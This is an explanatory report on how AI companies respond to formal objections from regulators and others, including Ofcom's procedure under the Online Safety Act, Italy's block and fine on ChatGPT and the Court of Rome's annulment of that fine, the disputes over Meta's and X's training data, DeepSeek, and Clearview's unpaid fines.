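# How AI companies respond when outsiders formally object to their deployments

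## Formal objections and the replies open to a company

A formal objection is a written demand, notice or order in which an identifiable outsider tells a company to change, limit or stop an AI system it has deployed. The outsider can be a privacy regulator, a state attorney general, a member of a legislature, a film studio, a website owner, or a private person whom a chatbot has falsely described. The system can be a model, a chatbot built on one, or an AI agent, which takes actions such as browsing and buying as well as answering questions. Such objections have accumulated since 2023, soon after chatbots and image generators became widely used.

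Formal objections and companies' replies to them bear on how far AI companies can govern themselves, that is, set, apply and police rules for their own AI systems without a law compelling them to. Companies publish many such rules. Their replies to outsiders' complaints are also worth collecting because it is harder for a company to control how it appears when it has to respond to someone else.

### Kinds of objection, from weakest to strongest

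Seven kinds of objection recur. In rough order of legal force they are:

| Objection | Who can send it | If the company ignores it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Anyone, including regulators | Nothing follows in law; the sender can add publicity or escalate | No fixed period |
| Cease-and-desist letter | A private party, usually through lawyers | Nothing by itself; the sender has to decide whether to sue | Days or weeks, as the sender chooses |
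| Legislator's letter | One member of a legislature, or a group | Nothing, unless a committee with the power to compel evidence takes it up | Usually a few weeks to answer |
| Information request | A regulator with a statutory power to ask | A fine in many legal systems, and sometimes prosecution | Weeks to answer; months before a fine |
| Formal notice with a deadline | A regulator with enforcement powers | A final decision, with a fine or compulsory changes | Months |
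| Blocking or suspension order | A court, or in some countries the regulator itself | Further penalties; an order to internet providers works without the company's help | Days if a regulator can act alone, months if it must persuade a court |
| Lawsuit | Anyone with a legal claim | The court can rule for the other side by default | Often a year or more |

The table's order is least strict at the bottom, because a newly filed lawsuit obliges the company only to answer it. Stronger obligations come from the judgment, or from an injunction (a court order to do or stop something) that a judge may grant while the case runs. One sender can also object at several levels. For example, a US state attorney general may sign an open letter, issue a binding demand for documents and then sue over the same chatbot.

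A letter's effect depends partly on what its sender can do next. In April 2026 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, wrote publicly to the online services that children use most, asking for better protection and warning that enforcement would probably follow if nothing improved. According to Ofcom's *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* (2026), Snap, Meta and Roblox committed to new measures against grooming, and Ofcom later opened an investigation into TikTok. The letter was not binding, but Ofcom can impose fines, and the same letter from a charity might have had no effect.

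### A regulator's procedure: the UK Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces, is a good example because the statute and guidance spell out each step. The Act covers AI only in part. In February 2026, Ofcom (2026) explained that a chatbot falls outside the Act if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases to answer, and it cannot generate pornography. This may have changed since. LexisNexis' *Practical guide to Ofcom's enforcement under the Online Safety Act 2023 (UK)* notes that the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, makes a range of amendments.

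Itai Tech Ltd, a small AI company, has been through almost the whole procedure. It runs Undress.cc, a "nudification" site whose AI tools edit photographs to make people appear undressed. Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025) records that the regulator opened its case on 9 May 2025 because the site appeared to have no effective age checks. Under Ofcom's *Online Safety Enforcement Guidance* (2024), opening a case means that the evidence merits a closer look and the matter is a priority. It implies no view on whether the company broke the law.

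On 24 June, Ofcom sent Itai Tech an information notice, which is a binding request for information under the Act. The recipient must answer accurately and by the date given. Ofcom can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer and can fine a company that fails to comply. Giving false information can be a crime. Ofcom can also send such a notice before it opens any investigation. Itai Tech did not reply, so Ofcom widened the case to include its failure to respond.

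Ofcom issued the provisional notice on 17 September. Section 130 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) lets Ofcom do this when it has "reasonable grounds for believing" that a company has failed in a duty. The notice must give reasons, and it may propose a fine and list steps for the company to take. The company can then make representations, which are its arguments and evidence in reply. Ofcom typically allows at least 20 working days for written representations and offers a hearing afterwards, but it can move faster where a continuing breach is doing serious harm or an unanswered information notice is delaying the case. Itai Tech had 20 working days to respond, and it finally handed over the information that Ofcom had asked for in June.

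A senior official who took no part in the investigation makes the final decision, and the test is stricter because Ofcom must now be "satisfied" that the breach occurred. The confirmation decision can require specific changes to the service, but only as it operates in the UK or affects UK users. It can also impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, plus a daily penalty while the breach continues. On 20 November, Ofcom fined Itai Tech £50,000 for the missing age checks and £5,000 for ignoring the notice. Ofcom said the larger fine took account of the company's choice to block UK users shortly after the investigation opened. The company paid, and Ofcom closed the case on 15 January 2026, a little over eight months after opening it.

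If Itai Tech had held out, Ofcom's remaining step would have been to go to court, because it cannot block a site on its own authority. It can ask a judge for "business disruption measures", which apply to third parties. A service restriction order requires payment firms or advertisers to withdraw from the site. An access restriction order requires internet providers or app stores to cut it off. Ofcom may seek an access restriction order only if a service restriction order has not prevented significant harm or would be unlikely to. Interim orders are available in urgent cases, but they require a similar level of evidence to full ones, according to a letter from Ofcom's online safety director to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths, 2026).

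A case outside AI showed the limits of these powers. In 2026 Ofcom fined the provider of a suicide forum £950,000 and prepared to ask a court to block the forum. The forum then tightened its geoblock, which shuts out visitors from a given country. In July, with the fine still unpaid, Ofcom (2026) announced that it had no legal route left, because a court order requires a continuing breach and an unpaid fine alone does not qualify. An AI company with no assets in Britain could presumably end up in the same position by switching off its product there.

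Ofcom has had trouble collecting fines in general. Griffiths counted 31 of them by October 2026, on 11 providers, for over £7 million in total. Two providers had paid, £135,000 between them, and Itai Tech must be one of the two. Ofcom attributes this to having started with small, risky services, most of them overseas, and says big firms with UK assets are more likely to pay. That is plausible, but those 31 fines don't show whether it is true. The maximum size of the fines is also in dispute. Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula* reports that Meta argued in court that Ofcom wrongly gave itself the power to set penalties on an "unprecedented level of magnitude".

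The pace of enforcement is also disputed. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) describes supporters of the Act who call its enforcement a paper tiger, and quotes Ofcom's defence that it has to consult, gather robust evidence and hear companies out. Both can be right. The case against X over its Grok chatbot had run for nine months by mid-October 2026 without a provisional notice. Ofcom says that informal pressure often prevents harm sooner than an investigation.

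### What a company can do in reply

Full compliance means doing what the objection asks for everyone it concerns. A partial fix meets the objection for some users, places or versions of the product and leaves the behaviour available in others. The most common partial fix is geoblocking, which switches off a feature or a whole service only for users in certain countries. It is hard to classify because it can fully satisfy a national regulator. Ofcom, the British regulator, has long accepted that a provider may block UK visitors instead of making the service safe for them, so Itai Tech's block satisfied it even though the tool stayed available elsewhere. Withdrawal goes further than a partial fix and means taking the product off the market.

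A workaround keeps the disputed behaviour going despite the objection or a technical barrier against it. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports a crude example from the suicide forum, whose landing page carried wording that promoted ways around the forum's first geoblock while the block was in place. The forum later removed the wording.

A company may also contest the objection and leave its product unchanged. It may deny that the sender has jurisdiction over it, or it may litigate. The message board 4chan did both. It ignored an information notice that Ofcom sent in April 2025, and according to Katten's chronology, it sued Ofcom in a US federal court two weeks after the provisional notice that August. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records that the regulator continued to act, with a £20,000 fine in October 2025 and penalties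 of £520,000 in March 2026.

Companies that accept a regulator's general authority may also sue over one use of it. Meta, TikTok and X received information notices from Ofcom in February 2026 asking, among other things, how many users had seen harmful content. They challenged the notices in the High Court and lost, as The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026) reported on 30 October. The Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026) lists five grounds of challenge, including that the notices went beyond Ofcom's powers and that Ofcom had made up its mind in advance. Although the challenge failed, about eight months passed between the notices and the ruling. In a separate claim that Meta brought in 2025, a judge gave permission to proceed in March 2026 and a hearing was first listed for late November, according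 to the High Court's *Meta Platforms Inc -v- Ofcom* (2026).

The two remaining replies are licensing and silence. In a licensing deal, the company pays the objector, or offers something else of value, for permission to continue. This suits disputes over copyrighted characters or a performer's voice much better than disputes over safety. A company can also stay silent. There is no penalty for ignoring a letter from a stranger, but Itai Tech was fined £5,000 for not answering an information notice.

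### Four questions for every case

Comparing cases this different requires asking the same questions of each. How much force did the objection have, including what the sender could do next? How quickly did the company change the product, and for how many of its users? Did anyone outside the company test whether the announced change altered what the product does? How did the matter end?

Retesting is easy to skip, but it can overturn a company's account of what it changed. Ofcom found the suicide forum's early geoblock ineffective partly because Samaritans, a suicide prevention charity, supplied evidence that a mirror site, a copy at another address, opened directly from the UK. A retest can be simple. When Ofcom fined Itai Tech, BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks* reported that the site could not be reached from a UK internet address. That supports the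 company's claim to have blocked British users, but it doesn't show what the tool still did for users elsewhere.

Whether an objection is legally binding matters most when judging a company's self-governance. A company that changes its product after a non-binding letter, rather than only under an order, gives some evidence that it can correct itself. Studies of voluntary commitments, which are public promises about safety or conduct that no law requires, approach the same problem by starting with companies' promises instead of outsiders' objections. Even a change made without an order may not be voluntary, since a studio's polite letter may carry the threat of a lawsuit, and a company may give way to bad headlines and call it principle. Refusals are also hard to interpret, because objections can be mistaken or overreach, and a company with sound rules should reject some of them. It helps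 to know whether the company gave reasons and let a court test them, or just carried on.

Ofcom reports that informal engagement works when a service is willing to engage, but that in some cases the riskiest services have resisted regulation most. If the same is true of AI companies, the industry could have a good average record of voluntary fixes despite serious failures at the few companies where the fixes matter most.

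### What the public record leaves out

When a company quietly fixes a problem or leaves a letter unanswered, it seldom makes the news. The unreported fixes make companies look more stubborn than they are, while the unreported unanswered letters make them look more responsive, and there is no good way to tell which group is larger.

The age-check campaign that caught Itai Tech offers a rare glimpse of how a whole field responded. Early in 2025, Ofcom asked pornography services how they planned to comply. That May, it reported that many had age checks in place or planned, across about 1,300 sites, and that a small number had chosen to block UK users. Some services never answered, and Ofcom opened investigations into two companies. A study of the investigations alone would have covered only the holdouts.

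The public rarely sees these exchanges because much of the process is confidential. UK law limits what Ofcom can disclose about the companies it regulates. Ofcom does not publish provisional notices, does not usually announce a decision to take no further action, and does not comment on failed settlement talks. The text of its provisional decision on 4chan (Ofcom, 2025) is public because a website under the name of Preston Byrne hosts it. Private letters are even harder to find because one side has to choose to release them, and a sender is most likely to do that when it wants to increase the pressure. The known cases therefore overrepresent open conflicts and famous companies, so any percentage calculated from them would be misleading.

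Trackers also provide little information about how companies reply. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which logs government action on digital policy, has a timeline of Ofcom's dealings with X, but all five entries are steps by the regulator. X's commitments on terrorist and hate content are listed under the day Ofcom accepted them. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, runs an AI incident monitor. The monitor's entry on Itai Tech, *AI Nudification Site Fined for Failing Age Verification Safeguards* (2025), has an AI-generated summary of the fine and explains why the event counts as an incident. The summary does not mention that the company had already blocked its British users.

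## Privacy regulators: ChatGPT in Italy and the training data of Meta and X

Privacy regulators in the EU can move faster than Ofcom, which has to persuade a judge before it can have a service blocked in Britain. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets a national regulator order a company to stop processing people's personal data, and a chatbot can hardly run without processing data about its users. Italy's regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, used that power against ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched it. The case lasted three years. The regulator's orders and the judgment that ended the case are public, so readers can follow OpenAI's replies almost one by one.

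### The block on ChatGPT and the conditions for lifting it

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers, possibly including 440 in Italy. The Garante learned of the bug from the press and opened an investigation that soon extended to other issues. *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Garante's subsequent penalty decision, sets out its concerns. OpenAI had told people too little about what it did with their data, and it seemed to have no legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT also gave out false information about people. And although OpenAI limited the service to people aged 13 or over, it did not check users' ages.

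On 30 March the Garante's president issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy and gave it 20 days to explain what it was doing to comply, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI immediately blocked Italian users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, but maintained that OpenAI was following privacy law, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

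Talks began within days. OpenAI offered a meeting on 3 April, its managers spoke to the Garante's commissioners by video on 5 April, and the company then asked in writing for the order to be lifted. The Garante agreed on 11 April to suspend it if OpenAI met certain conditions. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) sets out nine of them:

| Condition | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
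|---|---|---|
| Explain how training uses personal data, including data about people who don't use ChatGPT | 30 April | Published a privacy policy and help pages covering training |
| Let people object to training on data about them that came from third parties | 30 April | Added an online form for European users |
| Correct false data about people, or erase it if correction is impossible | 30 April | Took requests by email or form, and said it was still researching correction |
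| Show the privacy notice before sign-up, and to existing users when they return | 30 April | Put links on the home, log-in and sign-up pages, and showed existing users a pop-up window |
| Stop using contract as the legal basis for training on users' data | 30 April | Chose "legitimate interest" instead |
| Let users object to training on their own chats | 30 April | Added an opt-out |
| Ask every user's age and keep minors out | 30 April | Asked new users for a birth date, blocked those under 13, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm parental consent |
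| Introduce proper age verification | Plan by 31 May, in use from 30 September | Hired an outside firm, Yoti |
| Run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Placed an interview and newspaper notices without agreeing them first |

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of several legal grounds to use personal data. The Garante's fifth condition let OpenAI rely on either consent, which means asking people first, or legitimate interest, which means the company judges its own reasons strong enough to go ahead and people can object afterwards. OpenAI chose legitimate interest, which allowed it to keep training by default.

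OpenAI had to meet only the first seven conditions to return to the Italian market. The company wrote on 28 April that it had met them, and it reopened ChatGPT in Italy the same day, 29 days after the order. "We have met or clarified the issues", a spokesman said in ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). "Clarified" covers the correction of false data, which OpenAI had given people little more than a way to request. The age check was also weak, because a child can type in any birth date. The Garante had announced in its press release *ChatGPT* (2023) that new Italian users would have to declare that they were over 18, but OpenAI also let in teenagers who said a parent had agreed. The Garante later counted this age gate in the company's favour.

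OpenAI extended only some of the changes beyond Italy. The Garante had asked for most of the new tools "at least" for people connecting from Italy, and OpenAI offered its objection form across Europe. DW reported that users could also opt out of having their conversations used for training. But OpenAI adopted Yoti's age verification only for users in Italy.

### The conditions that came due after the reopening

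On the day ChatGPT returned, the Garante welcomed the changes but told the BBC that it still wanted the age verification system and the information campaign (*ChatGPT accessible again in Italy*). OpenAI delivered the age verification system more or less on time. At the end of May it sent the Garante five possible methods and pointed out that European regulators had no common position. The Garante replied that choosing was the company's job. On 29 September OpenAI announced that it had hired Yoti, which could estimate a user's age from a selfie or read it from an identity document. Yoti would pass only a session number and the result to OpenAI, not the photographs or documents. After a short trial OpenAI also added a credit card check.

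The Garante was dissatisfied with OpenAI's campaign. On the day of the deadline, OpenAI reported that La Repubblica had printed an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and that OpenAI had bought space in two newspapers for educational material about ChatGPT. It also proposed making a video with the regulator. Three days later the Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had not sought prior agreement, which the order required. OpenAI then offered to run messages on national television and radio. In June the Garante judged these plans below expectations and refused to let OpenAI use the Garante's logo.

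OpenAI met the seven conditions for reopening in 17 days, but it never satisfied the Garante on the media campaign, which was mainly for people who didn't use ChatGPT and had no other way of learning that OpenAI had probably collected their data. OpenAI still cooperated to some extent after the reopening, when it signed the Yoti contract. It cited its small size and the short deadline for the campaign, and a national media campaign is harder to arrange in a month than a web form. But the Garante had given up most of its leverage by letting ChatGPT reopen before the campaign was due.

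### The €15 million fine

The Garante signed its penalty decision on 2 November 2024 and published it on 20 December. It fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2023. The largest part, €9 million, was for starting training without a documented legal basis, providing poor privacy information and lacking age checks. Another €5.68 million was for failing to run the agreed campaign. Only €320,000 was for failing to report the March 2023 breach to the Garante, partly because few Italians were affected and OpenAI had repaired the bug quickly. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign.

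OpenAI said in its defence that it had launched ChatGPT as a free "research preview", had not expected it to become a mass consumer product, and began working to comply once Europeans took it up. Its lawyers started documenting the legal basis for training on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February, nearly a month before the bug. This is some evidence that OpenAI was correcting itself before anyone forced it to. But the draft was internal, and in late March Italians still had no age check and no adequate explanation of how OpenAI used their data for training.

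The Garante rejected the defence because a company has to comply before it starts processing data, however popular the product becomes. It called OpenAI's negligence serious. It also refused to count the short duration of the violations in OpenAI's favour, because they had ended only when it stepped in. It did give OpenAI credit for its later changes, such as the new privacy notices and the age gate.

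Italian law allowed OpenAI to close the matter by paying half the fine within 60 days, but the company went to court. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a financial guarantee for the full amount, which it did that May. Filing the challenge had automatically put the new campaign on hold.

### How an Irish office ended the Italian case

OpenAI won because of the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, which decides which regulator handles a company that operates across the EU. If the company has its main or only EU establishment in one country, that country's regulator becomes the "lead authority" and makes binding decisions for all the national regulators, in cooperation with them. If the company has no EU establishment, there is no lead authority, and each regulator can act in its own territory. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so Italy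 was entitled to act alone.

OpenAI incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug and six days before the Italian order. The day before, it had reported the data breach to the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, assuming the commission would tell the other regulators. OpenAI says it was already planning the subsidiary before the bug, though the timing looks convenient. The court made no finding on intent, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* notes that Google, Apple, Meta and TikTok had also set up Irish subsidiaries.

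The Irish regulator became OpenAI's lead authority under the GDPR on 15 February 2024, when it formally recognised the subsidiary as the company's establishment, not when the subsidiary was incorporated. The Garante had opened penalty proceedings 20 days earlier and continued them. It reasoned that Italy kept jurisdiction over violations that had ended by February 2024, while Ireland took over those still going on. It therefore sent the Irish regulator the complaint that ChatGPT produced inaccurate personal data and kept the rest of the case.

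On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the Court of Rome, annulled the whole decision. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators. Under that opinion, the one-stop-shop applies even if a company sets up its EU establishment during a case, and the case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists. The Garante issued its final decision more than eight months after the Irish recognition.

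The Garante had pointed out that the opinion "mainly" concerned continuing violations. The judge read "mainly" as a description of the usual case, since a company is more likely to move during a long violation than a short one, and found no legal basis for treating finished violations differently. She also thought the Garante's theory wrongly required a court to decide whether each violation was over, a question about the substance of the case, before it could determine which regulator was competent. She noted that other national regulators investigating OpenAI had passed their files to Ireland.

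The judge accepted one of OpenAI's ten grounds of challenge, the one about competence, and did not examine the others, which included training, the privacy notices, age checks and the size of the fine. She therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI paid no fine and got its guarantee back. Each side bore its own costs because the questions were new.

The Garante may not have appealed the annulment of its fine. PPC Land (2026) reported in June 2026 that it could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court, but no appeal has come to light since. As of 21 November 2026, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ended with the annulment, though a tracker can miss a court filing.

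Lawyers disagree about whether Ireland can take over the original complaints. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), says the case "merely changes hands" and that Ireland will presumably deal with it. Christakis and Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), doubt that Ireland can. They argue that a lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment in its country, and that most of the disputed conduct ended before OpenAI had one in Ireland. If they are right, neither Italy nor any other country can pursue that conduct. Any foreign company facing investigations across Europe, such as the Chinese chatbot maker DeepSeek, could then end them by opening an office there before the first fine.

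The court seems to have the better argument on the narrower question of Italy's competence, because other regulators read the rule the same way and a date is much easier to apply than a distinction between finished and continuing violations. But its reasoning doesn't resolve Christakis and Monga's objection. The judge noted that the 2019 opinion was meant to reduce the risk that no authority would consider itself the lead, and such a gap would defeat that purpose. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

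So far Ireland has given no sign of taking up the case. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists three new inquiries announced that year, none into OpenAI. Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023. By March 2026 none had issued a final decision about the launch period, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The clearest official finding on ChatGPT's early data collection comes from Canada, where regulators found in May 2026 that OpenAI had collected personal data without valid consent from the outset.

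### Replika, an earlier Italian block

The Garante had blocked another chatbot, Replika, before ChatGPT. On 2 February 2023 it issued a similar emergency order against Luka, the US company behind the app, which offers users an AI friend or romantic partner. The Garante was mainly worried about children and emotionally vulnerable people. Luka said that it excluded minors, but it had no way to check ages. OpenAI didn't check whether users met its minimum age of 13 either, and both companies began enforcing their age limits only after the regulator intervened.

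In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that at the time of the block the company had not identified a legal basis for its data processing and had given users inadequate privacy information. It also retested the age check Luka had added since the block and found it still deficient. By contrast, the Garante's account of OpenAI's changes comes largely from the company's own letters.

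Both the Cross-Border Data Forum and Christakis and Monga describe the OpenAI penalty as the only one in Europe over the launch of generative AI. Given the Replika fine, that is true only if Replika, which is several years older than ChatGPT, doesn't count as part of that launch. Luka had no establishment in the EU, so it could not use the argument that worked for OpenAI.

### Meta and X: training on European posts

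Ireland's Data Protection Commission has mostly dealt with AI training by negotiating. In June 2024 Meta was preparing to train its language models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. After what the Cross-Border Data Forum describes as intensive engagement with the commission, Meta agreed to pause. The commission issued no order or fine, and the pause lasted nearly a year.

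The regulator used the time to ask the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI training. In the opinion, adopted in December 2024, the Board accepted that companies can rely on legitimate interest if they pass a test applied case by case. Meanwhile, Meta wrote clearer notices, made it easier to object, and added technical safeguards, such as removing identifying details from the data and filtering what the model produces. It resumed in May 2025. Meta still trains on the public posts of adults who don't object, which was the main thing it had wanted to do, so the Cross-Border Data Forum overstates the change when it says the new terms "bore little resemblance to its original proposal". But the regulator did get people a year's notice and a better way to refuse before the training started.

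X had already been using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI, when Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the High Court in August 2024 for an urgent order to stop it. This was the first time any lead authority had used such powers over AI. X agreed to suspend the processing, and in September it made the commitment permanent, which ended the proceedings.

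X's permanent commitment covered only posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024, and did not rule out training on others. In April 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission announced a formal inquiry into X's use of European posts for AI training, so the settlement had evidently not resolved the underlying question. (A separate inquiry, which the commission opened in February 2026, concerns sexualised images made with Grok.) Stopping the use of posts also doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. Regulators therefore have good reason to prefer Meta's sequence to X's, but that sequence depends on the company announcing its plans and being willing to wait.

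### Meta in Brazil

Meta responded differently when Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, objected to much the same practice. On 2 July 2024, the ANPD ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI or be fined 50,000 reais a day. In the ANPD's view, Meta had given users too little information, made opting out too difficult and failed to protect children's data properly.

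Meta called the decision a step backwards for innovation. About two weeks later it suspended generative AI features it already offered in Brazil, such as a WhatsApp sticker maker. The order had been about training, so Meta withdrew more than the ANPD had asked. It may have worried that the features raised the same legal questions, or it may have wanted Brazilian users to notice what they were losing because of the dispute. Its public statements don't make its reasons clear, and both could be true.

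The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August after Meta agreed to a compliance plan. Meta would notify users by email and in its apps, offer a simpler objection form that people without accounts could also use, and exclude data from the accounts of under-18s until the authority finished its examination. Brazil reached roughly the same result in two months as Ireland did in eleven, and in both countries Meta kept the right to train on the posts of adults who don't object. The Irish process took longer partly because it also produced an opinion for all EU regulators.

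### Product changes without a ruling

One reading of this record, offered by the Cross-Border Data Forum, is that regulators got real changes without needing fines. Its article credits the Italian block with the privacy notice, the training opt-out and the age checks, and argues that neither these changes nor those produced by wider pressure would have happened voluntarily. The argument is convincing for the age checks, because OpenAI brought in Yoti only where a regulator had demanded it. It goes too far for the privacy documents, which OpenAI had already started on in January 2023. The company would probably have published something eventually, though perhaps not within a month and not for people who had never used ChatGPT.

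Notices, objection forms and age questions are easy for a large company to add. OpenAI told the Garante that it could not exclude all personal information from training, because its models need it to learn how language works and to answer questions. No regulator in these cases made a company stop training on personal data in general. X made the largest concession, which covered three months of posts.

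Europe still has no final ruling on whether the launch of ChatGPT was lawful. A company planning a launch today can read plenty of guidance, but it can't learn from the OpenAI case what happens to firms that ignore the rules. The same uncertainty exists outside AI. In the same month as the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million privacy fine against Amazon, largely upholding the violations but finding that the regulator had not properly assessed fault. According to Alliance Risk figures cited by PPC Land, courts have annulled or companies are contesting nearly 40% of all GDPR fines since 2018, measured by value.

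Both readings are right, and together they suggest that most of the Garante's influence on OpenAI came from its power to suspend the service. The suspension took effect within a day, and the changes it produced have outlasted the fine. The Rome judgment leaves part of that power intact. In urgent cases, the GDPR still lets a regulator that isn't the lead authority order provisional measures for up to three months, so Italy could probably block a chatbot again even if it could not fine the company afterwards. But OpenAI lost access to only one national market for a month for launching without what the Garante called minimum compliance measures. A company that weighed this in advance might well decide to launch first and fix problems when somebody objected.

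Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is trying to intervene earlier. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme, separate from the DPC's formal inquiries, in which the regulator reviews AI products with companies before launch. For example, several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents and similar tools could reach through users' accounts. On 4 December 2026, the regulator announced in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools and AI model* (2026) that it had told them this would break the GDPR and that they had committed not to do it. If they keep to that, it will protect many people who never knew that an agent could read their messages, but nobody else can check because the regulator did not name the companies.

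## Companies that deny a regulator's authority: DeepSeek and Clearview AI

OpenAI escaped its Italian fine by showing that Ireland had authority over its case. Two other companies have gone further and claimed that no European privacy regulator has authority over them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, told Italy this in January 2025 but cooperated with South Korea over much the same concerns. Clearview AI, an American company that sells face recognition to police forces, has made the same claim for years and has left almost €100 million in fines unpaid.

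### DeepSeek in Italy

Millions of people downloaded DeepSeek's chatbot within days of its worldwide launch in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked the two Chinese companies that run it what personal data they collected, why, on what legal basis and where they stored it, according to Security Affairs' *Italy's data protection authority Garante blocked the DeepSeek AI platform*. The Garante (2025) also asked what information DeepSeek used for training and, if it scraped personal data from the web, how it informed the people whose data it took. The companies had 20 days to answer.

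The companies behind DeepSeek replied within two days to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. The Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) reports that they said they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory", ordered the companies the same day to stop processing Italian users' data, and opened an investigation.

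By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. But the order applied only to the two companies, and it didn't require internet providers to block DeepSeek's website. D'Ottavio notes in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* that the order also had no effect on the underlying model, which is open-source. People in Italy could still run a copy on their own computers without sending any data to DeepSeek.

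The ban was still in force in March 2026, when the Cross-Border Data Forum described DeepSeek as "effectively excluded from the Italian market". There has been no public sign since then that the Garante has lifted it.

DeepSeek's legal position looks weak. The GDPR covers a company with no office in the EU if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour. Developers choose the countries in which app stores list their apps, so the Italian listing would have weakened any argument that DeepSeek had merely put a chatbot on the internet and Italians had found it.

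### DeepSeek in South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission also wrote to DeepSeek's headquarters about its handling of personal data and analysed the service, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws* (2025). This time DeepSeek didn't dispute the regulator's authority. It appointed a local representative, and on 15 February 2025 its app disappeared from the Korean versions of both app stores. The Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) describes this as a pause by DeepSeek while it worked with the authorities. The suspension covered only new downloads, and ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025) notes that the website remained available.

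In April the commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' information and prompts to companies in China and the United States without consent, according to Reuters' *South Korea says DeepSeek transferred user data, prompts without consent* (2025). Italy's questions had evidently concerned a real problem. The app returned to Korean app stores on 28 April, with a privacy policy in Korean and a statement that DeepSeek complied with Korean law. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported that DeepSeek had accepted only some of the commission's recommendations. No second suspension is known.

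DeepSeek has not explained why it treated the two regulators differently. It may have learned from the Italian block that flatly denying a regulator's authority could shut it out of a market. It may also have seen more risk in conceding to Italy, because admitting that the GDPR applied would have made it harder to resist every other regulator in the EU. Whatever the reason, DeepSeek was able to meet a privacy regulator's main demands within about ten weeks when it wanted to.

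### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview runs what the Seventh Circuit's *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026) calls "a search engine for faces". It collects photographs from public websites, including social media, and converts each face into numbers that describe its geometry. A customer uploads a picture of an unknown person and gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages they came from. Clearview claims to hold more than 60 billion photographs, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group.

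Five European regulators have fined the company:

| Country | Date | Fine | Clearview's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Early 2022 | €20 million | No reply to papers sent through the Italian consulate in New York |
| UK | May 2022 | £7,552,800 | Appealed, and the case continues |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Nobody came to collect the papers |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying | Ignored a formal notice and skipped its hearing |
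| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Publicly denied that the GDPR applied |

Clearview's EU fines total €95.7 million. The company had not paid "a single euro" by April 2025, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation by Greek and Italian journalists. In October 2025, noyb reported that Clearview was still ignoring the EU decisions and had not challenged any of them in court. No payment has been reported since.

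Regulators had trouble even delivering the fines. The Greek authority sent its decision through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York, but no Clearview representative had come to receive it, according to an internal document from September 2024. "We don't expect to get the payment," one Greek official told Solomon. Officials said they had considered a reprimand but chose the maximum fine for its symbolic value.

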